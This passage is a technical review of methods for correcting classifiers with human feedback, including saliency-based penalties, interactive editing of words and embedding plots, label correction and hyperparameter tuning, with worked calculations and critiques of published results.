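The researchers measured performance by AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a network that relies on a reversed signal gets a lower one. To judge a saliency map, they highlighted as many pixels as the mask contained, then divided the number of pixels in both the highlighted area and the mask by the number in at least one of them.

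On the crosses, the ordinary network had an AUC of about zero. The corrections moved the map away from the box, and runs with better maps also had better scores. The table gives the X-ray results, averaged over ten runs. The overlap figures use integrated gradients, a kind of saliency map that averages derivatives between a black image and the actual one.

| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
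|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Shuffled images only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

Most of the methods helped on pneumonia, and some helped a little on hearts. But ActDiff had the highest AUC on pneumonia and the worst map, while GradMask improved the map but its AUC was no better than guessing. Across individual X-ray runs, the researchers found no positive correlation between overlap and AUC. When they removed the spurious signal from the data, ordinary training reached 0.93 on hearts and 0.76 on pneumonia. No method improved on that pneumonia score, and ActDiff lowered it to 0.60.

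Viviano and colleagues suggest two reasons for the mismatch. A convolutional network slides the same filters across the whole image, so a filter it learns inside the mask can also respond to something outside. The mask may also contain part of the spurious signal. In the pneumonia data, the direction of the X-rays changed the average appearance of the lungs as well as the shoulders, so a network could use this spurious signal from the lung pixels alone.

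The pneumonia result is weaker evidence than it seems, because no method brought the map close to the boxes. If the boxes covered a tenth of the image, highlighting pixels at random would give an overlap of about 0.05. The experiment therefore can't show how the network would have performed with a properly corrected map.

ActDiff's gain on pneumonia may not come from its penalty. In a wider search for settings, the researchers found a version with a penalty weight of about $10^{-12}$ that still reached an AUC of 0.71. At that weight the penalty should be negligible beside the classification loss, although the researchers suspect that the small boxes make it powerful even at tiny weights. The gain more likely came from a learning rate nearly 600 times lower than the ordinary network's, together with a stopping point chosen on validation data in which the signal was also reversed. GradMask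 used almost the same learning rate as ordinary training, so its penalty probably did help.

### What a better picture can show

A saliency map shows where the influential pixels are but not what the network detects there. Teso and colleagues give the example of a map that highlights a red sports car, when the predicted class might depend on the object being a car, a sports car or red. People can also find a map convincing when the network has learned nothing useful. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) compared networks trained on real and random labels, and concluded that an analyst could mistake some maps from the random-label networks for legitimate ones.

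The same caution applies to the plots in SpaceEditing and HILL. When the training objective rewards a certain layout, a plot with that layout shows mainly that the optimisation worked. A user who pulls two clusters apart and sees them still apart after retraining has learned little about how the network will handle new images. To find out whether the network has improved, the user needs a measure that the edit loss doesn't target, ideally accuracy on data where the suspected signal is missing or reversed.

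Better saliency maps did not consistently make classifiers more accurate in *CAMAL* (Hundal, Dong and colleagues, 2026). The method rewards a classifier for saliency inside an object's outline and penalises it for saliency outside. *CAMAL* compares this with a method that takes its target regions from guesses by CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. On breast ultrasound images, one network's overlap was 38.0 per cent with the outlines and 2.8 per cent with the guesses, but its accuracy was 85.5 per cent with both. Across 18 combinations of network and image collection, each method was more accurate about half the time. Hiding the highlighted pixels lowered the network's confidence faster with the better maps, so the maps did reflect a difference in what the network used. However, the test images came from the same collections as the training images, so better maps might still matter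 for images from other sources.

Training with outlines often gave higher accuracy than ordinary training, but this doesn't prove that the outlined regions were right. In *From Attribution to Action* (2025), even an arbitrary target for the saliency map, each pixel's brightness, gave better results than training without a target, although targets learned for the task did better still. HILL's gains may likewise come more from the extra loss than from the participants' judgement.

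Scores on data that resembles the training data can also hide whether a correction helped. Viviano and colleagues repeated their X-ray experiments with validation data that contained the same spurious signal as the training data, as is usual. On pneumonia, GradMask and ordinary training both had an AUC of 0.92 on the validation images and 0.37 on the test images. On hearts, GradMask raised the test AUC from 0.64 to 0.74, but the validation AUCs were close, at 0.98 and 0.96. The researchers therefore recommend using data from a different source to choose the penalty's weight.

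### Good decisions about single words

Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, studied what happens when people improve a text classifier one small change at a time. They worried that people would focus on individual errors and overlook how each change affected the whole classifier. For example, if the word "best" causes a classifier to mistake "not the best film" for praise, removing the word fixes that error but takes away useful evidence for classifying many other reviews.

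The main experiment had 25 participants who had taken a machine-learning course or built machine-learning models. Each received a classifier trained on 400 film reviews to label reviews as positive or negative. The classifier was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, so participants edited its input words rather than the hidden features of a neural network. They decided whether to keep each of the 56 most informative words. For each word, they saw ten examples of its use and the classifier's F1 scores on 100 development reviews with and without it. After each decision, the program retrained the classifier before showing the next word.

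Participants removed about half of the words. Average F1 rose from 0.767 to 0.807 on the development reviews but fell from 0.774 to 0.763 on 2,500 test reviews. Wu and colleagues report that the fall was not significant (p = 0.23), but their standard deviation of 0.019 would put the change almost three standard errors below zero, so one of these figures is probably wrong. Either way, the corrections did not improve average F1 on the test reviews.

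The feedback was too noisy to guide 56 decisions. A single word typically changed the displayed score by 0.04 or 0.05, only four or five of the 100 development reviews. Participants mostly trusted their own sense of a word. In a statistical model of their choices, the strength of a word's positive or negative meaning counted about three times as much as the score.

To find out whether other conditions would help, the researchers simulated users in 97,200 runs with three text collections, three types of classifier and several sizes of training set. One simulated strategy started from the most badly misclassified document and changed features until the classifier labelled it correctly. This strategy did not differ significantly from the other two, though the researchers had expected it to be the worst, and none of the three improved the classifiers on average. Edits helped slightly with 500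 labelled texts but did harm with 5,000, presumably because a person's guesses about words add less when the classifier has more data.

Wu and colleagues suggest that people check the quality of the data and look for patterns in the errors, and that programs treat feedback as uncertain evidence instead of a command. Judging whole hidden features, as in FIND, covers more of the classifier at once, but the crowd's edits to the abusive-post classifier still increased its bias.

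### Redirecting a classifier without retraining it

People might still use a correction to check whether a particular answer is right. Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always ...*, using a bird species classifier that compares patches of a photograph with patches of similar training images. Users could choose which patches it compared and then see its new answer. Their choices changed the prediction for that photograph but not the network's weights, so the study tested people's use of a classifier rather than its training.

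Eighteen people, mostly graduate students in machine learning, made 1,400 decisions about whether to accept the classifier's original answer, which was wrong for half of the photographs. For each decision, they had either a fixed explanation or an interactive one. They rejected wrong answers 60.1 per cent of the time with the fixed explanation and 59.4 per cent with the interactive one. Overall accuracy was 72.7 and 73.6 per cent, respectively. The experiment included fewer than 700 decisions about wrong answers, so it could have missed a benefit of several percentage points.

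Choosing new patches sometimes gave users false reassurance. They rejected the classifier's original wrong answer 65.4 per cent of the time when the new patches led it to the correct species, but only 52.6 per cent of the time when it repeated the wrong answer. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the birds were mostly large and well centred, so there was often little to gain from choosing other patches.

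### Using the same data twice

A person's feedback can also add less information than it seems to. Training data contain chance patterns, such as a word that occurs mostly in favourable reviews. If a tool shows a person this pattern and the person confirms it, the program may count the confirmation as new evidence, although it came from the same reviews. Daee, Peltola and colleagues call this double use of data in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction* (2017). They add that validation data become a second training set if people adjust the model in response to the results, as some HILL participants did.

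Their remedy is to estimate what the person knew beyond what the program had shown. Suppose the program displays a probability $m$ that a word is relevant, and the person answers with a probability $f$. If the person combined the displayed number with their own knowledge by Bayes' rule, the strength of that knowledge is

$$\frac{f/(1-f)}{m/(1-m)} .$$

If the program shows a probability of 0.70 and the person repeats it, the ratio of the person's odds to the program's is 1, and the answer adds nothing. A program that treated the answer as independent evidence would multiply its odds of 2.33 by 2.33 and raise the probability to 0.84. Disagreement has a much larger effect. For the word "good", the program estimated 0.26 and participants answered 0.71 on average, a ratio of about 7.

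Daee and colleagues tested the remedy on a program that predicted star ratings from reviews of kitchen products, using 500 training reviews and 824 possible keywords. Participants moved sliders to judge the relevance of 70 keywords, and the analysis included 45 of the 48 people. For 22 of them, the sliders started at the program's own estimates. The mean squared error on test reviews was 1.835 without feedback, 1.744 with this group's raw answers and 1.705 with the remedy applied to those answers. The remedy reduced the error for every participant in the group. The other 23 participants saw no estimates, and their answers reduced the error to 1.749.

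The raw feedback was therefore of considerable value despite the double use. The correction may also go too far. Among people who had not seen the estimates, answers correlated with them at 0.33, probably because both the people and the program had identified relevant words. Among those who had seen the estimates, the correction reduced the correlation from 0.46 to about zero, so it seems to have removed some genuine agreement. Ten of the 22 said they had not paid much attention to the estimates, which also conflicts with the assumption behind the formula.

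Tools that let people move points, such as SpaceEditing, do not yet have an equivalent remedy, because dragging a point across the screen involves no displayed probability to divide out.

### Where corrections of this kind have worked

Corrections based on saliency have succeeded when people already knew the spurious signal and could outline it. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, tested several such methods on collections including Decoy MNIST and ISIC. In Decoy MNIST, a patch added to each training image of a handwritten digit indicates which digit it is. In ISIC, which contains photographs of skin lesions, a network can use bandages instead of signs of disease.

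They also improved on RRR. A derivative describes only the effect of tiny changes to one image, so RRR can make it small while the network still responds strongly to larger changes to the patch. Their method, R4, penalises the largest derivative across a range of changes to the masked pixels. One version estimates this maximum from random samples, and another calculates an upper limit for it. The table gives percentage accuracy, first averaged across groups of images and then for the worst group.

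| Training | Decoy MNIST | ISIC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.9 / 22.4 | 82.0 / 51.7 |
| RRR | 92.2 / 85.4 | 72.5 / 63.0 |
| R4, random samples | 93.3 / 88.9 | 87.3 / 78.2 |
| R4, upper limit | 97.0 / 94.7 | 85.4 / 71.5 |

These are large gains, and on the skin images R4 raised both the worst-group and average figures. RRR raised the worst-group figure but lowered the average by almost ten points. Ghitu and colleagues found that RRR had made the network insensitive to the lesions as well as the bandages.

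The patch and the bandages can be masked without hiding the digit or the lesion, but the direction of an X-ray changes the whole image, so no outline can separate its effect from the lungs. Even with suitable data, human annotations do not always help. In *Divisive Decisions* (2025), training on human annotations of the difference between two classes' maps raised the AUC for detecting synthetic faces from 0.602 to 0.651, but did not improve performance on familiar data or on the other generalisation tasks.

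When the signal is easy to outline, a person may not have to mark every image. Ghitu and colleagues report that their method worked with masks on only a fifth of the training images. On Decoy MNIST, they also found that the upper-limit version performed almost as well with fewer masks, until none were left.

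## Moving points compared with correcting labels

In SpaceEditing and HILL, every picture already has a label, so a user who wants to correct the network could change labels instead of moving points. Any added benefit from moving a point depends on whether the label is right, wrong, too simple for a borderline picture, or about something other than what the user cares about.

### The label is right and the prediction is wrong

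The parked truck in the toy network has the correct label, but the network gives "car" a probability of 0.72. The next update raises the truck score whether or not anyone has touched the plot. The label also pushes on the feature vector. With each class's probability minus its label as the derivative, the direction of that push is

$$-\big[\,0.72\,(2,\,0.5) - 0.73\,(0,\,1) + 0.01\,(-1,\,0)\,\big] = (-1.43,\; 0.37).$$

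Suppose a user drags the dot from (1, 2) to the centre of the truck cluster at (0, 2.5). The move's direction, (−1, 0.5), is about 12 degrees from the direction in which the label already pushes the dot, so the edit mostly repeats the label's effect.

The two pushes differ in how long they last. The push from the label fades once the network is confident. At a truck probability of 0.99, no derivative exceeds 0.01 in size, wherever in the truck region the point lies. An edit loss with a fixed target keeps pulling until the point arrives. This could help if it leaves a wider gap between classes for new pictures to fall into, but a program can supply the same kind of pull from the labels alone. Three losses for this purpose are common:

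- Centre loss penalises a picture's squared distance from the average feature vector of its class.
- Triplet loss, which SpaceEditing adapts, requires a picture to be closer to one of its own class than to one of another class, by some margin.
- Supervised contrastive loss compares a picture with all the others in the batch and rewards similarity to those that share its label.

For a picture $i$ whose feature vector $z_i$ has length one, the supervised contrastive loss is

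$$-\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)} \ln \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a \neq i}\exp(z_i \cdot z_a/\tau)},$$

where $P(i)$ contains the other pictures with the same label and τ is a setting. Take a batch with one other truck, whose similarity to the parked truck is 0.6, and one car, whose similarity is 0.8. With τ = 0.1, the fraction is 0.12 and the loss 2.13. If training changes the similarities to 0.9 and 0.5, the loss falls to 0.02.

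*T-DuMpRa* (2026), which adds this loss to cross-entropy for medical images, argues that cross-entropy mainly adjusts the borders between classes, while the contrastive term shapes the arrangement of the points. This slightly overstates the difference, since Papyan and colleagues found that cross-entropy also pulls the points of each class together.

The gain from such losses varies a lot. In *Generalizing Supervised Contrastive learning*, Jeong and Hero (2025) trained a ResNet-18 with each loss, then used clean labels to fit a linear classifier to its feature vectors. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

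| Training data | Cross-entropy | Supervised contrastive |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.8 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 64.7 | 68.9 |
| CIFAR-10, labels scrambled with probability 0.3 | 80.7 | 86.4 |

On CIFAR-10 with clean labels, the gain is 0.7 points. HILL's best participant gained 1.6, but from a much weaker starting point.

The editing studies often used small datasets, where the contrastive loss may hurt performance. SpaceEditing's users, for example, worked with about 400 images. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) reports that with 2,000 training images, the contrastive loss came last among the methods compared on all three datasets because each class had too few examples.

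Centre loss automatically pulls every picture towards its class centre, much as most HILL participants did by hand. In *Improving Fine-Grained Rice Leaf Disease Detection via Angular-Compactness Dual Loss Learning* (2026), centre loss alone did much worse than cross-entropy. Combined with ArcFace, a loss that requires a minimum angle between classes, it raised one network's accuracy from 98.0 to 99.2 per cent, but another network reached the same accuracy with cross-entropy.

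Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Variance & Greediness*, compared seven losses on five image collections by checking how often a test picture's nearest neighbour belonged to the same class. Four of the losses came first on at least one collection. A contrastive loss built around class centres packed each class tightly and did poorly on fine distinctions. On a collection of 196 car models, it found a neighbour of the right model 12 per cent of the time, against 43 per cent for the supervised contrastive loss. Zeng and colleagues warn that the extreme tightness may come from a mismatch between the loss and the way they measured distance. Even so, a user who pulls every dot to the centre of its cluster risks erasing differences within the class.

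A person might still choose well which pictures to work on. Triplet loss does a similar selection automatically, because it is zero for any picture that already satisfies the margin. In Zeng and colleagues' runs, only about 38 per cent of the samples in a batch contributed to triplet loss, compared with 65 per cent for contrastive loss, and triplet loss produced updates more than twice as large. The pictures that contribute are those too close to another class, and SpaceEditing's guide directs users to much the same ones.

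A loss computed from labels cannot add information that the labels lack. In the SHIFT biographies, for example, such a loss would group the professors as tightly by gender as by profession. To justify moving a correctly labelled point, a user needs to know something the labels don't contain, beyond the fact that the picture shows a truck.

### The label is wrong

Suppose a photograph of a car has the recorded label "truck". A network with two classes computes a single number $h$ for it and gives "truck" the probability $\sigma(h) = 1/(1+e^{-h})$, so positive values mean truck and negative ones car. For this photograph, $h$ is −2 and the probability of "truck" is 0.12. The network is right, but the tool marks the picture as a mistake. A user who looks at it sees a car and drags it to the centre of the car cluster, at −3. The combined loss is

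$$L = -\ln \sigma(h) + \lambda\,(h+3)^2 .$$

At $h = -2$, the derivative of the first term is 0.12 − 1 = −0.88, which pushes the picture towards the trucks. The derivative of the second is 2λ, which pushes it towards the cars. With λ at 0.11, as in the ultrasound experiment, the first push is stronger, and the picture moves towards the trucks until the two balance at $h = -0.34$. The network then gives "truck" a probability of 0.42, up from 0.12, so it is less sure of the correct answer, "car". With λ at 1, the two balance at $h = -2.54$, where the probability of "truck" is 0.07, but the wrong label still pushes the picture towards the trucks at every update. Because all pictures share the network's weights, the conflict also affects other pictures of cars.

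Changing the label to "car" turns the first derivative into 0.12 − 0 = 0.12, which pushes the picture further towards the cars, so the edit has nothing left to correct. The new label also stays in the data for every network trained on it later, whereas a moved point exists only in one representation of one network.

A user who follows SpaceEditing's guide may worsen the effect of a wrong label. The guide points to the cluster of the recorded class, so if a car is mislabeled as a truck, the user would drag it into the truck cluster.

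How often this happens depends on the collection. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. They found that about 12 per cent of the original labels were wrong and 3.8 per cent of the images contained no object from any class. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) gives examples of such errors, including a digital watch labelled "stopwatch" and a warplane labelled "projectile".

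Wrong labels are much more common among the pictures that networks get wrong, which are the ones editing tools highlight. Guo measured this in *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), using Volkov and colleagues' new labels. The last column of the table shows how many images a person would have to check, on average, to find one wrong label.

| ImageNet validation images | Wrong labels | Images checked per wrong label |
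|---|---|---|
| All | 11.1% | 9.0 |
| Misclassified by one ResNet-50 | 28% | 3.6 |
| Misclassified by all 66 classifiers tested | 61% | 1.6 |

Of the images that all 66 classifiers missed, another 26 per cent had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Only 11 per cent were correctly labelled and showed a single kind of object. It therefore makes sense to check the label of a repeatedly misclassified ImageNet image before moving its point.

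The risk is far smaller on CIFAR-10. Guo counted a label as wrong if another class got the most votes from about 50 people. That was true of 0.8 per cent of the test images, or about 80 of 10,000. A network with 87 per cent accuracy, like those in the HILL study, misclassifies about 1,300 of the 10,000 images, so wrong labels can explain at most about 6 per cent of its mistakes.

These figures all concern images the networks had not trained on. A network can memorise a wrong label in its training set and then predict it, in which case no outline or pink box marks the picture. To find such errors, a program has to score each training picture with a network that was not trained on it.

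Jeong and Hero's table allows a rough comparison between cleaning labels and reshaping the representation. Compared with cross-entropy training on scrambled labels, switching to a contrastive loss raised accuracy by 5.8 points, and restoring the labels raised it by 12.1. The experiment favours cleaning because random scrambling damaged up to 15,000 of the 50,000 training labels. Real errors are fewer and mostly confuse similar classes, so correcting them should bring smaller gains. The researchers also fitted the final classifier with clean labels in every case, which helps the contrastive loss.

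Volkov and colleagues scored existing networks against the corrected labels, without retraining any. Accuracy rose by up to 1.2 points for networks trained on ImageNet labels and by 5 to 6 points for general-purpose models that handle both text and images. Part of the increase comes from a more lenient scoring rule, under which any object in the picture is a correct answer. But the increase, which came from scoring alone, is as large as many of the gains reported for editing tools, so a few wrong test labels could hide an edit's effect or make it appear to have one.

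Correcting labels properly is hard work. Volkov and colleagues trained seven annotators, who studied each group of related classes before labelling it, and still had to revise the guidelines repeatedly. On a set of difficult images where the language model GPT-4o disagreed with the annotators, they accepted its answer, at least in part, about half the time. The two complete relabellings of the validation set agree on whether the original label is right for only 86 per cent of images. Voting is also laborious. The CIFAR-10 test set took roughly 500,000 votes, or about 6,000 for each wrong label found, though a screen like Guo's would make most of them unnecessary.

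### The example lies between two classes

Neither class is wrong for the archaeologist's transitional bronzes, so an archaeologist working on a plot might naturally place the dot between the two clusters. The archaeologist could instead assign a soft label $q$, which divides the probability among classes, such as 60 per cent late Shang and 40 per cent early Western Zhou. The derivative of the loss with respect to each score then becomes $p - q$, so the push stops when the network's probabilities $p$ match $q$.

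In a two-class network like the one above, with positive values now meaning late Shang, this soft label brings $h$ to 0.41, where the probability of late Shang is 0.6. If the expert keeps the recorded label "late Shang" and drags the dot to 0.41 instead, the classification loss keeps pushing it towards certainty. With a squared edit loss and λ = 0.11, the two losses balance at $h$ = 1.35, where the network gives late Shang a probability of 0.79. At λ = 1 the probability is 0.64, so moving the dot gets close to the expert's 0.6 only if the edit loss is strong.

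A position on a plot is also harder to interpret than a pair of probabilities. The network may not give two classes equal probability at the midpoint between their clusters, and if the plot shows ten classes, that midpoint may lie inside a third cluster. A soft label avoids these problems, but people have to supply the probabilities, for example by voting. If 30 of 50 people call a blurred picture a cat and 20 call it a dog, the soft label is 0.6 cat and 0.4 dog.

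*Generative Cross-Entropy* defines label smoothing, a common training method, as taking the same small share of probability from each picture's recorded class and spreading it evenly over all classes. With ten classes and a share of 0.1, the recorded class ends up with 0.91 and each of the others with 0.01. The smoothed labels make the network less certain in general but contain no information about which pictures are ambiguous or which classes they resemble.

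Soft labels can shape the hidden layers as well as the output. In one of Jeong and Hero's losses, a picture's soft label determines how much the picture counts towards the centre of each class. An expert could therefore enter "60 per cent late Shang" and let the program work out where the bronze's feature vector belongs among the others.

Some images that seem to lie between two classes belong fully to both. According to Volkov and colleagues, a third of ImageNet's validation images need more than one label. One image labelled "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a desk and a mobile phone. Placing its point halfway between the mice and the keyboards, or giving each class a soft label of 0.5, would treat the image as ambiguous. It is better to label all the objects and have the network predict separately whether each class is present.

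Unlike class probabilities, a placement can still show which particular pictures an example resembles. If these resemblances matter, an expert could also name the groups and label them, as Zhou and colleagues did with shapes and decorations.

### No label exists for the grouping

People often explore a collection without classes in mind, then notice a pattern and want the computer to organise everything else to match. One way to do this is semantic interaction, a technique from visual analytics. The user drags a few items together or apart, and the system infers what they have in common and rearranges the rest. There is no classification loss, so moving an item cannot conflict with a label.

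*DeepVA* (2020) does this without changing the network. It takes 512 features per picture from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and measures the distance between pictures $i$ and $j$ as

$$D_w = \sqrt{\sum_k w_k\,(x_{ik} - x_{jk})^2}.$$

Multidimensional scaling then places the pictures on a plane so that their separations match these distances as closely as possible. When the user drags some of them, the program searches for weights $w_k$ that reproduce the new separations. Suppose two pictures of deer have the same value for an antler feature but differ by 4 in a background feature. With both weights at 1, they are 4 apart. Lowering the background weight to 0.1 puts them about 1.3 apart.

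The researchers tried three sorting tasks, each with 100 pictures: green ground against sky or sea, deer against birds, and deer with antlers against deer without. They repeated each task with two older kinds of features, colour histograms and hand-designed descriptions of local patterns. Only the network's features worked for all three tasks. Colours worked for the ground but not for the deer. The local patterns more or less worked for the ground and the deer, but needed over 30 interactions for each. With the network's features, moving three deer and three other pictures produced two clear clusters, although deer and birds were already fairly well separated beforehand. For the antlers, one of the 512 features ordered the deer roughly by how much antler they had.

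In all nine demonstrations, the researchers dragged the points themselves and judged the results by eye. The demonstrations still show that a network can already contain a feature for something that was never a label in the task, and that moving a few points can be enough to find it.

Reweighting fails if no combination of existing features captures the pattern. Two later systems therefore retrain the network. DeepSI, which works on texts, adjusts the language model BERT to reduce

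$$\sum_{i<j}\big(\lVert y_i - y_j\rVert - \lVert h_i - h_j\rVert\big)^2,$$

where $y_i$ is the position to which the user dragged a document and $h_i$ is its feature vector. If the user puts two articles 0.2 apart and their feature vectors are 1.5 apart, the pair adds 1.69 to the loss. Bian, Faust and North (2023), in *NeuralSI*, compared DeepSI with a faster version that replaces multidimensional scaling with a small trained layer.

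Their case study used 62 articles about risk factors for COVID-19, which an expert had chosen to cover cancer, kidney disease, neurological disorders and smoking. At first, the plot mixed all four topics. The researchers dragged three articles on each topic into a corner of the screen and retrained. DeepSI then placed all 62 in the right clusters, including the 50 that nobody had moved. NeuralSI left cancer and kidney disease overlapping slightly and needed six more moves to separate them. But NeuralSI was faster, taking between 3 and 14 seconds to respond to a move with 1,000 documents, depending on the collection, while DeepSI took between 93 and 152.

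In *ImageSI*, Lin, Faust and North (2024) applied retraining to pictures. The plot initially grouped pictures of sharks and snakes by species, and they wanted to group them by whether the animal's mouth was open. They dragged eight pictures of open-mouthed animals to one corner and eight of closed-mouthed animals to the opposite corner. One version of the system used the same loss as DeepSI, and another used a triplet loss, which treats pictures dropped near each other as similar and those dropped far apart as different. The triplet version separated open from closed mouths cleanly, while reweighting did not.

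Lin's master's thesis, also called *ImageSI* (2024), adds three more tasks. The table gives silhouette scores multiplied by two, with 1 as the target.

| Sorting task | Reweighting | Retraining on distances | Retraining on triplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open or closed mouths | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| One horse, several horses, horse with person | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Maturity of edamame pods | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
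| Number of seeds in the pod | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.84 |

Retraining did better on every task, but the scores exaggerate how well the network learned the new idea. The user had moved 16 of the 20 shark and snake pictures and 24 of the 30 pictures in the horse task, so most of each score reflects pictures whose positions the network had just been trained to reproduce. The COVID-19 study is a better test of whether an edit extends to new items, because only 12 of its 62 articles were moved.

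These experiments also probably did not need dragging. Putting 16 animals into two corners conveys the same information as labelling eight of them "open" and eight "closed". In Lin and colleagues' simulations for the two distance-based methods, the simulated user conveyed only group membership, because it set the distance between two pictures to 0 if they belonged to the same group and to √2 otherwise. These studies compared dragging methods with each other, but not with a classifier trained on the same few labels.

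Dragging has two possible advantages over labelling. The user can begin to sort before deciding what the groups are or how many there should be. The distance-based loss can also represent an order or a gradual change, such as from small antlers to large ones, which a set of classes cannot. Lin and colleagues recommend this loss for such tasks and the triplet loss for distinct groups, because the triplet loss largely ignores how far apart the user placed the points. They add that a retrained network keeps what it learned from earlier moves, so unrelated or contradictory later moves may confuse it. Reweighting is easier to redirect to a new question.

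### Arranging pictures in order to label them

Moving pictures around can be useful even if no network learns from their positions. In *Spatial Labeling*, Chang, Lee and Igarashi (2021) asked 16 people with no special knowledge of dogs to sort photographs by breed. Each person labelled 50 photographs in an ordinary interface, which showed one photograph at a time beside a list of 20 breeds. They labelled another 50 on an open canvas, where they arranged all the photographs and breed names by similarity before assigning any labels.

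| | One at a time | On the canvas |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, all breeds | 43.5% | 37.6% |
| Easy breeds | 13.2% | 10.0% |
| Ambiguous breeds | 49.9% | 40.2% |
| Very ambiguous breeds | 64.1% | 63.0% |
| Labels given with confidence | 47.1% | 59.6% |
| Average time | 16 min 47 s | 17 min 55 s |

The overall reduction in errors was just significant (p = 0.04), and among the three levels of difficulty, only ambiguous breeds showed a significant improvement. On average, the canvas prevented about three errors per 50 photographs and took 68 seconds longer, or roughly 23 seconds per error avoided. That is little extra time, although 11 of the 16 people preferred the ordinary interface because it was simpler.

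Confidence rose more than accuracy when people used the canvas. Of the labels they felt sure of, 19 per cent were wrong in the ordinary interface and 22 per cent on the canvas. Since they also felt sure more often on the canvas, the number of confident mistakes rose from about 4.5 to 6.6 per 50 photographs. Anyone who rechecked only the doubtful labels would therefore miss more errors after using the canvas.

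Chang and colleagues could not tell whether arranging the photographs taught people to distinguish the breeds or just made them more careful. The canvas also showed many photographs side by side, and that alone may have produced the result. A grid of fixed photographs would separate the effect of seeing them together from the effect of moving them. Another limitation is that the answer key consists of ImageNet's own labels.

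## Editing compared with hyperparameter tuning and longer training

One can also try to improve a classifier by changing how the network trains, leaving the data and the representation alone. Wei and colleagues objected that such tuning is indirect and often takes several attempts. Both objections are fair, but the deep-learning researcher in SpaceEditing also needed three rounds of editing. Someone who only wants higher accuracy has no reason to prefer editing unless it improves accuracy more for the same effort.

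### What the settings change

In the toy network, one update at a learning rate of 0.1 raised the probability of "truck" for the parked truck from 0.27 to 0.43. A rate of 0.01 would have raised it to only 0.28. A rate of 1 would have raised it above 0.99, but would probably have worsened the network's predictions for other pictures that share those weights.

Weight decay is a kind of regularisation, the general name for measures that keep a network from fitting accidents of its training data. It shrinks every weight a little at each update:

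$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} + \mu w\right),$$

where η is the learning rate and μ the strength of the decay. With η = 0.1 and μ = 0.01, a weight that the loss no longer supports loses about 63 per cent of its size in 1,000 updates.

The number of epochs also matters, and its effect depends on the learning rate. Many schedules lower the rate towards the end of training, so five more epochs at the full rate can produce quite a different network from five more at a falling rate. If the objective has several terms, their weights are also hyperparameters.

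Hyperparameter tuning and longer training change the representation, but neither can target a specific part of it. Weight decay, for example, shrinks the "street" and "wheels" weights alike. Tuning is therefore indirect, which may not matter when the goal is to raise accuracy.

### How a search finds good settings

Random search draws each setting independently from a range, trains a network with each combination drawn, and keeps the combination with the best validation score. People usually draw learning rates on a logarithmic scale, so values between 0.0001 and 0.001 are as likely as values between 0.01 and 0.1. The chance that at least one of $n$ draws falls among the best 5 per cent of combinations is $1 - 0.95^n$, which is about 95 per cent for 60 draws.

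Model-based search uses earlier trials to choose the next one. The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) divides past trials into a good group and the rest, then proposes settings that are common in the good group and rare elsewhere. SMAC trains a random forest to predict the score from the settings. CMA-ES draws settings from a normal distribution and adjusts the distribution's centre and shape after each batch of results.

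*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared such methods on a small language model with 14 hyperparameters. Each trial took five minutes, and each search had 24 hours. The default settings gave a validation score of about 0.991, where lower is better. Random search reached 0.987 on average and TPE reached 0.977. Much of the difference arose because 56 per cent of the random trials ran out of memory, compared with 11 per cent for TPE. The best result, 0.974, came from a hybrid in which Claude Opus 4.6 could override some of CMA-ES's proposals, so a program can also supply some of the judgement that a person brings to training.

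### How much tuning gains

The benchmark study *Image Classification with Small Datasets* (2022) is the most relevant to the editing tools, because most of its training sets have about 500 images, close to the 400 in SpaceEditing. It compared ordinary cross-entropy training using default hyperparameters with the same training using hyperparameters chosen by a search of 100 to 250 trials. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with each class weighted equally.

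| Images | Default settings | Tuned | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 50 per class | 46.5 | 55.2 | 8.7 |
| Bird species | 53.2 | 70.8 | 17.6 |
| Skin lesions | 57.3 | 64.5 | 7.2 |
| Satellite images | 83.5 | 90.6 | 7.1 |
| Medieval handwriting | 48.1 | 70.2 | 22.0 |

These networks started from random weights, and the defaults came from work on much larger collections. SpaceEditing's network was pre-trained, so it probably had less to gain from tuning. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed many hyperparameter searches, mostly on tabular data, and found that about 38.5 per cent improved the test score by less than 0.001.

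The benchmark also tested ten specialised methods for small datasets, and only one clearly beat tuned cross-entropy. In the papers that introduced such methods, the cross-entropy baselines scored between 3 and 29 points below the benchmark's own. The new methods seem to have been tuned while the baselines were left at their defaults.

One of these methods, the cosine loss, shows how an added or altered loss can look better than it is. It beat cross-entropy at six of the eight weight-decay values tested, but cross-entropy did better when both used their best learning rate and weight decay. The usual weight decay was too weak for so few images, and this hurt the cosine loss less than cross-entropy. An edit loss could similarly help by providing regularisation that the baseline lacks.

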